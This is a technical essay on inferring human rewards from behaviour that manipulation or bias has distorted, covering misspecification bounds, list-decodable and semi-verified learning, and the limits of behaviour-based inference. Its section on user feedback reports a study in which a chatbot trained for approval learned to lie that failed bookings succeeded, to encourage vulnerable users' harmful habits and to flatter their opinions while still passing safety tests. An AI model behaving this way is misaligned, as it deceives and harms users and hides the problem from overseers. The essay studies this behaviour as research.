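*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about people who are still learning to act well. If they follow the softmax model, the error in the inferred reward has a bound that depends on how often they visit each state. Assuming only that their average loss shrinks to zero is not enough in general, because a person can meet that assumption while revealing little about how they rank the worse actions, as when someone stays out of casinos.

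The 95 evenings the person stayed away from the casino are still evidence. If the learner knows they could have gone, it can infer that a visit is worth less to them than an evening at home. But these evenings don't show whether, once inside, the person would rather leave at once or play for an hour with a fixed budget. If the person's sober choices elsewhere show how much they mind losing money and how much they enjoy company, the learner could also build a reward from these features and apply it to the casino. Its predictions there will be wrong if the casino has an attraction or a drawback that the features leave out.

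### Errors that many people share

Collecting judgements from many people, as developers often do, averages out independent mistakes but not mistakes in a common direction. Suppose that, without outside influence, labelers comparing two chatbot answers prefer the more accurate one 55 per cent of the time. If flattery in the other answer makes 15 per cent of labelers choose it regardless of accuracy, the accurate answer's share falls to 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.4675. If those 15 per cent answered at random instead, the share would be 0.5425. The table gives the approximate chance that the collected judgements rank the accurate answer first.

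| Number of answers | 15 per cent answer at random | 15 per cent choose the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

More data corrects the ranking when the contamination is random answers, but makes the learner more certain of the wrong ranking when it is flattery. At 100 answers, the share favoring the better option is less than one standard error below one half, so a careful learner would call the result a tie. At 10,000, the share is 6.5 standard errors below one half, and the same learner would be sure that the worse option is better.

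The counterexamples that d'Orsi and colleagues give for regression show that even a slight excess of positive errors can make the data identical to data with balanced errors and slightly different weights, so no amount of data separates the two cases. Recovery can fail even when each error is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose people rate a film whose true rating is 0, and a campaign adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to every rating. The ratings then look exactly as they would if the true rating were 1 and the campaign had subtracted a random amount between 0 and 1. If a single coin toss decides whether the campaign adds or subtracts, each rating is as likely to be pushed up as down, but all the ratings move in the same direction, so their average doesn't converge to the true rating.

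If the flattery worked on most labelers, checking them against each other, as signed trust does, would favour the flattered ones. Labelers whom the flattery did not reach would provide useful information, but recruiting more people from the same population would not.

### How sensitive reward inference is to a wrong model of the person

All these failures come from fitting a softmax model to behaviour it does not describe. Behaviour can depart from the model because of manipulation, but also because people misjudge risks and undervalue the future. Theorists have asked how far such departures can mislead a learner in general.

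Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare the model a learner assumes with how the person actually chooses. They measure the gap by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, for any data set and any gap, however small, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value.

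The proof makes the person deviate from the learner's model at exactly the actions in the data. In Hong and colleagues' example, actions range from 0 to 1, and the data contain a single action. The reward has one parameter, θ, which favours high actions when it is near 1 and low actions when it is near 0. The true person follows the softmax model except when θ is almost zero. They are then a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny window around the observed one. The window is so narrow that the overall gap between the person and the model stays small. If the observed action is close to 1, the learner infers a high θ, although the best explanation under the true model is a θ of almost zero. Hong and colleagues consider this case too contrived to be likely in practice.

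Their second theorem is more encouraging. It requires that both the assumed and the true choice probabilities be strongly log-concave, which means that, as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward at no less than some minimum rate c. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (average KL divergence over the states the person visits)

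Halving the gap halves the bound on the error, so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter bound. Under the condition, as Hong and colleagues explain it, an action that loses appeal as the reward changes must not regain it as the change continues. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla.

The evening example satisfies this informal version but not the condition itself. With a fifth of the evenings manipulated, the probability of gambling for a sober reward difference r is

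0.19 + 0.8/(1 + e^r)

This never falls below 0.19, however much the person values reading, because the manipulated evenings remain. Its logarithm therefore levels off, whereas a strongly log-concave curve would fall ever faster. The levelling starts at r = 0.83, below the sober value of 1.386, so the theorem gives no guarantee here. Hong and colleagues warn that using the bound when its conditions fail could lead to very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

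Their experiments support the optimistic result for ordinary human errors. In small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often a move would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and varied how closely the assumed model matched these players. The reward error shrank steadily as the model improved. However, each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, and all the simulated people were trying only to do the task, whereas a person under manipulation may have a second goal.

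Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that two sets of reward parameters can be very close by the ordinary distance even when the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and they call log-concavity an opaque condition. Their own measure ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for opposite rewards. By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the softmax, can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed behaviour differs at all from what the model predicts.

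A near-tie shows why. Someone who reads 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost identically to someone who reads 49.9 per cent of the time, but their reward differences are +0.004 and −0.004, so their rewards point in opposite directions. This hardly matters for a single choice between two options, but Skalse and Abate chose the measure because a system that optimises a reward follows its direction, however small the reward is.

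They also prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can be serious. With a discount factor of 0.90, adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change the person's behaviour, whatever the function Φ, because the added terms cancel along any path. The learner therefore can't tell such rewards apart. If the true discount factor is 0.91, −0.01Φ(s′) is left over, which is a reward of −10 for moving into a state where Φ is 1,000. A wrong assumption about how actions change the state can do similar harm. A wrong temperature is harmless by their measure because it only rescales the reward.

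Both papers can be right, because the pessimistic results cover every mathematically possible reward and the optimistic ones cover well-behaved models and natural mistakes. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out implausible rewards might avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. A manipulator that chooses when and where to act is closer to the worst case than a person who makes a natural mistake, such as forgetting about gravity.

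A learner can infer a person's rewards much better if it knows what kind of error the person makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew how simulated people were irrational with one that always assumed the softmax model. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a poor reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the softmax learner infers that the two are worth about the same.

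A learner may also have to infer a hidden state from incomplete observations. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the bias this introduces into the reward. If the learner matches the strength of a penalty on the weights to the average error in its beliefs about the state, the bias shrinks with the square root of that error, so beliefs a hundred times more accurate reduce it about tenfold. If the hidden state were whether the person is sober, the learner would first need accurate beliefs about that, but in the late-evening example its beliefs are wrong.

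### Feedback from users whom a system can influence

A manipulator that seeks out weak points need not be malicious or even human. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to earn approval from simulated users and found that it learned to influence them. Carroll and colleagues had described this incentive for influenceable rewards.

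The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, it talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. The same Llama model also simulated the users' feedback, except when users asked for advice, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

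- In therapy-style talks, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this.
- Users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

When all the users were open to influence, the chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged the habits, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions, and agreed with extreme political opinions. After a booking failed, it sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

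Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users' background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' text implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while it gave the rest appropriate advice.

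As in the late-evening example, the contamination is concentrated, but in certain users rather than certain hours. The contaminated fraction was 0.02 across all users but close to 1 among those the chatbot targeted. Their feedback was consistent and easy to predict from the background text, so a method that looks for implausible answers would detect little. The chatbot learned directly from the feedback, without a separate reward model, but a flexible reward model fitted to the same feedback would probably also learn that vulnerable users want encouragement.

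Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, yet improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original. The main weakness of the evidence is that all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, and argue only that a small minority of real users might give this kind of feedback.

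*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used similar settings to examine what such users reward. Simulated users who wanted encouragement gave lower rewards to answers that hedged or deflected and higher rewards to answers that asked questions. On political questions, the reward depended mostly on how well the answer matched the user's beliefs, and refusals and warnings lowered it. Safety training could increase or reduce harm, depending on the environment's design. A few simple features of the wording helped predict the reward, so the feedback was regular in the way that feedback from a genuine preference would be.

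Users can also steer a shared model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a language model spread false information to everyone.

### When context or a second setting exposes the pattern

One reply is that a pattern is easier to detect than scattered errors, provided the learner records enough about each episode. Suppose a betting app sent the person messages only on the 20 manipulated evenings. A learner that knew this could compare the 20 late evenings with messages, when the person chose reading 5 per cent of the time, to the five late evenings without, when they chose it 80 per cent of the time. Those five evenings contain 50 choices, so the standard error of the 80 per cent is about 6 points, small enough for the learner to conclude that lateness alone does not make this person prefer gambling.

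The comparison needs late evenings without messages. If the app had sent messages on all 25 late evenings, the learner could not separate the effect of the hour from the effect of the messages. The choice of which context to record also matters. Lateness is context too, and recording it allowed the manipulated evenings to determine part of the inferred reward. Each recorded detail divides the data into smaller groups, which manipulation can dominate more easily. A detail helps if it separates manipulated from sober episodes in the same situation.

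Data from another setting can serve the same purpose. If the person spends two weeks without a phone and reads on late evenings, the learner has reason to doubt that gambling at home reflects a preference. This inference requires manipulation to be rarer in the second setting and the sober reward to be the same in both. The second condition may fail, since a person on holiday may have different tastes. Likewise, the flattered labelers' shared error would show up only by comparison with a group that saw the answers without the flattery.

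Hong and colleagues cite 2019 work by Shah and others, who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from the same data, and recommend combining behaviour with other sources of information.

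The booking service already has such a source. The tool's log records whether the booking went through, so a developer could compare it with the chatbot's claim and discount a thumbs up that followed a lie. The therapy conversations have no equivalent log. A full transcript would show that the chatbot encouraged a user's drug habit and that the user approved, but the developer would still have to decide whether that approval reflects what the user wants.

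## What can be recovered when most episodes are manipulated

When most episodes are manipulated, a learner can't assume that the larger group is genuine. It can still narrow the sober reward down to a few candidates, then use a little outside information to choose among them. Computer scientists call the first step list-decodable learning and the second semi-verified learning.

### A short list instead of one answer

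Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied the case where only a fraction 1 − ε of the data, possibly far below one half, comes from the distribution of interest, and assumed nothing about the rest. A list-decodable method returns at most m answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

No method can avoid returning a list, because the manipulated data can include rival groups that look just as genuine as the sober one. Suppose the person reads with probability 0.8 on the 30 per cent of evenings that are sober. A manipulator who controls the other 70 per cent could make them read with probability 0.05 on 30 per cent of all evenings and with probability 0.5 on another 30 per cent. The record then fits three different people equally well, each with a different sober group, and any single answer is wrong for at least two of them.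 Each rival group must make up at least 1 − ε of the record, so there can be at most 1/(1 − ε) separate groups, and the list has about that many entries.

The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues starts by giving every data point its own parameter vector instead of fitting one vector to all of them. It then solves

minimise Σ cᵢ fᵢ(wᵢ) + λ tr(Y), with every wᵢ inside the ellipse Y

Here fᵢ is the loss on point i, wᵢ is that point's vector, and cᵢ is its weight, which starts at 1. The penalty tr(Y) is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, so it keeps the vectors close together. Bad points can influence good points' vectors only by changing the shape of the ellipse.

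The next step removes points that have too few similar neighbours. For each point, the algorithm looks for an average of other points' vectors that fits it almost as well as its own vector does. The average must draw on at least half as many points as there are clean ones. A clean point has many similar neighbours, so its loss hardly rises. If a point's loss rises sharply, the algorithm reduces its weight and solves the problem again, repeating this until the ellipse is small enough. Finally, it groups vectors that lie close together, repeats the procedure within each group and returns one candidate per group. A few odd evenings would lose their weight, but a large group of similar manipulated evenings would keep theirs and produce its own candidate.

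The guarantee rests on two conditions. The clean points must not pull the fit in very different directions, which the paper measures by a number S, the largest spread of their gradients in any one direction. The loss on each point must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at some minimum rate κ whichever way the parameters change. The list then has at most 1/((1 − s)(1 − ε)) entries, and one of them lies within a distance of order

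(S/κ) × √( log(2/(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)s) )

of the truth, where the user sets s between 0 and one half. With ε = 0.7, s = 0.1 allows three candidates. Raising s to one half allows six and divides the bound on the error by about 2.2.

For estimating an average, the conditions reduce to bounded variance in the clean data and a large enough sample. On a sober evening of ten choices, the number of reading choices has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.26. With ε = 0.7, the theorem guarantees a candidate within about 3.2 choices of that mean, up to an unspecified constant factor. This guarantee is loose, but with 100 choices per evening, the same calculation gives an error of about 0.1 in the probability of reading.

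### Longer lists and smaller errors

Part of this looseness is unavoidable, because a large manipulated group leaves room for many slightly different explanations. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) calls a candidate consistent if a share 1 − ε of the observed data could have been drawn from it. Every outcome must then occur in the data at least 1 − ε times as often as it would under the candidate.

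In the evening example with ε = 0.7, a reading probability of 0.8 passes this test, and so does any value from 0 to about 0.07. The low values form a range because the manipulated evenings make up 70 per cent of the record, and different selections from them, each containing 30 per cent of all evenings, can give slightly different averages. If the list contains 0.035 and 0.8, every value that passes is within about 0.035 of an entry. To reduce that distance to 0.01, the list needs five entries.

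Earlier efficient algorithms kept the list short and accepted an error of at least about √log(1/(1 − ε)) standard deviations. Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could bring the error down to any chosen level t. They proved that it can, for normally distributed data with the same known variance in every direction. The necessary length is

exp( C × log²(1/(1 − ε)) / t² )

for some constant C, and they proved that no method can do substantially better. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For fixed ε and t, their algorithm's running time is polynomial in that number, even for an error of 0.01.

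But the list grows very quickly as t shrinks. If C were 1 and ε were 0.7, it would need about four entries for an error of one standard deviation, 330 for half of one, and 12 billion for a quarter. The theorem establishes what is possible in principle, but it doesn't yet provide a practical way to get precise answers from a mostly manipulated record.

### How close the guarantees come to rewards

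No published list-decodable guarantee appears to cover rewards fitted to choices or Bradley-Terry comparisons in general. The evening example is an exception because it has only two options, so the reward difference can be computed directly from an estimate of the average number of reading choices. This direct calculation doesn't work for a reward with many weights.

Charikar and colleagues considered logistic loss, the loss of the Bradley-Terry model, and called their bound for it "essentially vacuous". The bound allows an excess loss of order 1/√(1 − ε), which is above 1 even before multiplying by a constant, while setting all weights to zero gives a loss of only 0.69. Their stronger theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't apply to single comparisons. One comparison gives information only about the difference between two options, so the loss is flat in every direction that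 leaves this difference unchanged.

Results for linear regression come closer in one respect, because they can use episodes. In *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, Das, Jain and colleagues (2022) assume that each source supplies a batch of n observations and that each batch is either wholly genuine or wholly untrustworthy. Each genuine batch needs only about 1/(1 − ε) observations, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm returns at most 4/(1 − ε)² candidates, or 44 when ε = 0.7, and one of them is within about σ/√(n(1 − ε)) of the true weights, where σ is the size of the noise. Das and colleagues explain that, without batches, earlier lower bounds suggest the problem may not be solvable in polynomial time.

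Batches also help after the list is complete. A learner can set aside a few observations from each batch and test which candidate predicts them best. It could then sort a person's evenings by the reward they follow, though it would not learn which reward the person follows when sober. The main practical difficulty is that the batches must be long. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) looks for methods that work with shorter ones, because sources that provide many samples are often hard to find.

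### One trusted evening

In semi-verified learning, the learner has the same untrusted record plus k data points known to come from the clean distribution. Charikar and colleagues show informally that this problem is closely related to producing a list of candidate answers. About log m trusted points are enough to choose from a list of m candidates. Conversely, a method that needs k trusted points can produce a list without any, by repeatedly drawing k points at random from the untrusted record and treating them as trusted. If 30 per cent of the data are clean, three random points are all clean about once in 37 draws, so a list of about 37 candidates is likely to include a good answer.

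The trusted points may be far too few to learn from alone. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) points out that a learner can still use them to choose the candidate that agrees with them.

In the evening example, EM on the untrusted record has already found two candidates, with reading probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05. The learner now observes one evening that it knows to be sober. Each reading choice adds ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.77 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of 0.8, and each gambling choice subtracts ln(0.95/0.2) = 1.56. With k reading choices out of ten, the ratio is

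2.77k − 1.56(10 − k)

This is positive when k is at least 4. A sober evening has at least four reading choices with probability 0.9991, so one trusted evening almost always identifies the right reward. A single trusted choice would identify it with probability 0.8.

A typical sober evening, with eight reading choices, favours the reading reward by about 190 million to one. That is enough to correct a learner that started with odds of nine to one that the person is a gambler. This learner would need five reading choices instead of four, and the probability that a sober evening includes at least five is 0.994.

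The untrusted record still contributes most of the precision. If the person read seven times on the trusted evening, a learner using only that evening's data would infer a reward difference of 0.85. The combined method uses the evening only to choose among candidate values from the untrusted record, and gets the sober value of 1.386.

Choosing between similar candidates takes more trusted data. If the manipulation had lowered the reading probability only to 0.6, a choice based on one trusted evening would be correct with probability 0.68, and it would take ten evenings to raise that to about 0.99. The same problem limits the high-accuracy lists of Chen and colleagues, where many entries lie close together. Choosing from a list of length L takes a number of trusted points proportional to (log L)/t². With ε = 0.7, t = 0.25 and all constants set to 1, that is about 370 points. Averaging trusted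 points alone would take about 16 per dimension, so the untrusted data would reduce the number of trusted points needed only in problems with more than 23 dimensions.

Trusted evenings must also cover the right situations. When manipulation is concentrated late in the evening, the learner can't use a trusted early evening to tell which late evenings were sober. It needs a trusted late evening. More generally, it needs at least one trusted evening for every situation in which the two labels could be swapped independently, and the casino example has no such evening.

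### Recovering one group's preferences from many people's ratings

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) applies the semi-verified model to preferences, although in a simple yes-or-no form. In its example, a company has a large set of product ratings and wants to know what students like, but it did not record which customers were students. It can hire a few students to rate a small random sample of the products.

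Each customer rates r random products, and each rating by a student is wrong with probability p. Meister and Valiant proved that the company can recover almost all of the students' preferences if the share of students is above

1/(2 − 2p)^r

With ten error-free ratings per customer, the threshold is 1/1024, so more than 99.9 per cent of the customers could be trying to mislead the company. If a fifth of the students' ratings are wrong, the threshold rises to about 1/110.

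The argument relies on counting patterns of answers, of which there are 2^r for any r products. If the share of students is above the threshold, their true pattern must appear in more than a fraction 1/2^r of the ratings of those products, however the other customers answer. The learner can therefore rule out every pattern that doesn't. This excludes at least one pattern for each set of products, because the 2^r patterns can't all appear in more than that fraction of the ratings. These exclusions leave only a few broadly different sets of preferences, and the number of trusted ratings needed to choose among them doesn't depend on the number of products. At the threshold itself, the other customers can make every pattern equally common, and the ratings then contain no information.

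This tolerance requires on the order of n^r customers, where n is the number of products and r is the number of ratings per customer. For 100 products, that is 10,000 customers with two ratings each, or 10²⁰ with ten ratings each. A platform with millions of users might meet this requirement for two or three ratings per user, but a single person's evenings would never provide enough data.

### A majority of adversarial labelers

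When a crowd provides the labels, the learner can choose which questions to check. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider a setting where a majority of the workers may collude to give wrong answers, but a trusted expert answers a limited number of questions correctly. A majority can also be wrong without malice. They mention a survey in which over 60 per cent of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

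Let a share ε of the workers be adversarial, and let the others err with probability at most η on any question. The largest group that can agree on a wrong answer consists of all the adversaries and the honest workers who happened to err, a share of

ε + (1 − ε)η

If the share of workers who agree on an answer is larger than the share of adversaries, the answer must be right, and the learner can accept it without checking. If the agreement is weaker, the learner asks the expert and drops the workers who disagreed with the expert. Adversaries therefore either answer correctly or are exposed on questions worth checking. The number of expert answers needed does not grow with the data set, and the crowd has to answer only a constant multiple of the number of questions needed with error-free labelling.

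Zeng and Shen say their method can handle, for example, 80 per cent adversarial workers. The proof also requires η to be below (1 − ε)/16, which is 1.25 per cent in that case, so the honest minority must be almost perfect. A person who gambles on a fifth of choices while sober is far above that limit.

They also allow workers to compare two items, which reduces the number of individual labels needed. But their goal is to classify items correctly, not to learn how much people value them, and their limit on errors applies to every comparison. When the honest share is at most one half, the error rate must be below 1/32. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this holds only for reward differences above 3.4. Comparisons between options of similar value, which make up much of preference data, would exceed the limit.

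Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, replace the expert with occasional checks against what they call axioms, such as safety rules or facts that a system can verify. They use the checks only to judge the evaluators, because the rules are too sparse to define the whole reward. After each check, an evaluator's weight falls by a factor exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the distance between the evaluator's feedback and the axiom and η is now a preset learning rate. If biased evaluators are on average further from the axioms by a margin γ, their total weight after t checks is at most

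(number biased / number truthful) × exp(−ηγt)

With four biased evaluators for every truthful one and ηγ = 0.1, fifty checks reduce this to 0.027. The bound doesn't depend on a truthful majority.

What can be recovered depends on the margin between the options being compared. Labelers who favour flattering answers might be as reliable as anyone else on arithmetic or basic safety, so checks on those subjects would not lower their weight. Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that an adversary who adapts to the checks must keep its bias below about twice the checks' noise level, and argue that the adversary is then no longer effective. This limit is less reassuring for close comparisons, where a small consistent bias is enough to reverse a preference.

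### What makes an episode trusted

For a single person, the most concrete way to tell which episodes to trust is a record of what could have affected them. A patient's medication diary shows on which evenings they took a drug, and an app's log shows when it sent messages. These records don't depend on whether the person read or gambled, so they can provide information that the person's choices don't.

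The accuracy of such a record matters more when sober evenings are rare. Suppose a diary omits one dose in twenty and the learner trusts every evening without a recorded dose. With ε = 0.7, the learner trusts the 30 per cent of evenings that were sober and another 3.5 per cent whose dose wasn't recorded, so about one trusted evening in ten is actually manipulated. With ε = 0.95, nearly half are. If the patient takes the drug every day, every trusted evening is a manipulated one with a missing entry.

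Timing can cause a larger error. If a drug's effect outlasts the evening on which the person took it, the person may not be sober on later evenings without a dose. A persuasion log has the same weakness. In the thought experiment about Bob, exposure to conspiracy theories changes what he wants from then on, so he is not in his natural state even on days without new exposure. Only his behaviour from before the first exposure would reflect that state, and his interests might have changed since then for ordinary reasons.

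Even a perfect record of what happened to a person doesn't show which condition better reveals what they want. If the drug were a painkiller that let someone concentrate on a book, the evenings with the drug might be the better guide. A message from an app might mislead its reader or tell them something useful. Someone has to judge which influences distort a preference and which help a person act on it.

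### Why behaviour alone doesn't separate values from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a learner can't derive such judgements from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R).

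Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner connects the two. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The learner can't even choose a safe compromise, because an earlier theorem implies that whatever it does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. More observation doesn't help, because this bound holds even if the learner can predict the person perfectly.

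Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
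- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the program's length. A person who wants R and pursues it with certain biases is about as simple to describe as one who wants −R and systematically gets it wrong. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". On that view, the person in the evening example wants to gamble on some evenings and read on others, and there is no manipulation to correct.

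The softmax model avoids these explanations by assuming that people more often choose what they value more. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption, which a learner can't deduce from observation. Trusting an evening requires another normative assumption, that the person's choices that evening reflect what they want, apart from ordinary noise. Defining manipulation also requires such an assumption. The paper suggests that a system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward, but applying this definition requires knowing the reward first.

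One objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with absurd pairs of laws and starting conditions, such as an empty universe with a law that lists every later event, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. But a physicist can often be content with a theory that predicts well. Absurd explanations of a person also predict well, but reward inference has to separate the person's values from their errors, because a system that acts on the reward will try to satisfy the values and avoid the errors.

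A more specific objection is that only informal arguments support the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The formal results show only that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest. Human values and biases are complicated, but the shortest program for a person's behaviour might still contain them. Whether it does is an open question, and the answer may depend on the programming language used to measure length. Excluding the three absurd explanations by name would also take very little extra information, although slightly altered versions of them would remain.

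For manipulated evenings, the important explanation is the reversed one, which swaps the sober and manipulated labels. The objections do little against it because the swap keeps the same two rewards and the same grouping of evenings, so neither description is noticeably shorter.

People routinely judge one another to be drunk, pressured or deceived, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as a sign that humans share many normative assumptions, and suggest building these into the learner. The assumptions would then be easier to examine, but they would still be normative judgements rather than facts about behaviour. Where people disagree about whether an influence was manipulation, the built-in assumptions would have to favour one view.

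### When the trusted set is wrong

Trusting a manipulated evening misleads the learner as strongly as trusting a sober one helps it. The learner then chooses the gambling reward with probability 0.999. An evening with no reading choices multiplies the odds in favour of gambling by almost six million. The learner then treats the person's sober evenings as the manipulated ones and infers a reward difference of −2.944.

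Wrongly trusting an evening can leave a learner worse off than having no trusted data. When only a fifth of the evenings are manipulated, a mixture model that treats the larger group as sober gets the right answer, but one wrongly trusted evening would override that assumption.

Independent mistakes are fairly easy to guard against. If each trusted evening has a 10 per cent chance of being manipulated, as with the imperfect diary at ε = 0.7, a learner that trusts one evening picks the wrong reward about 10 per cent of the time. With five trusted evenings and a majority vote, that falls to about 0.9 per cent. Most of the trusted evenings must still be unmanipulated, so the limit of one half now applies to the trusted set, which contains only a few evenings that someone can examine closely.

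Mistakes that affect all the trusted evenings are harder to guard against. If the drug's effect lasts for days, or if the app's designers decided that their own messages don't count as persuasion, every trusted evening may be manipulated. The untrusted record can't reveal the mistake, but a learner could compare trusted sets with different origins, such as evenings without a recorded dose, behaviour from before the treatment began and the judgement of someone who knows the person well. If these sets lead to different rewards, either at least one set is wrong or the person's wishes have changed.

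A manipulator may also try to influence which evenings count as sober. The easiest way would be through the person's own reports, which manipulation can distort just as it distorts confidence scores and rankings. A person could protect themselves by stating, while sober, which conditions should disqualify their later choices. The learner would then have to follow that statement even when the person later objects, and would need a way to tell an objection made under manipulation from a genuine change of mind.
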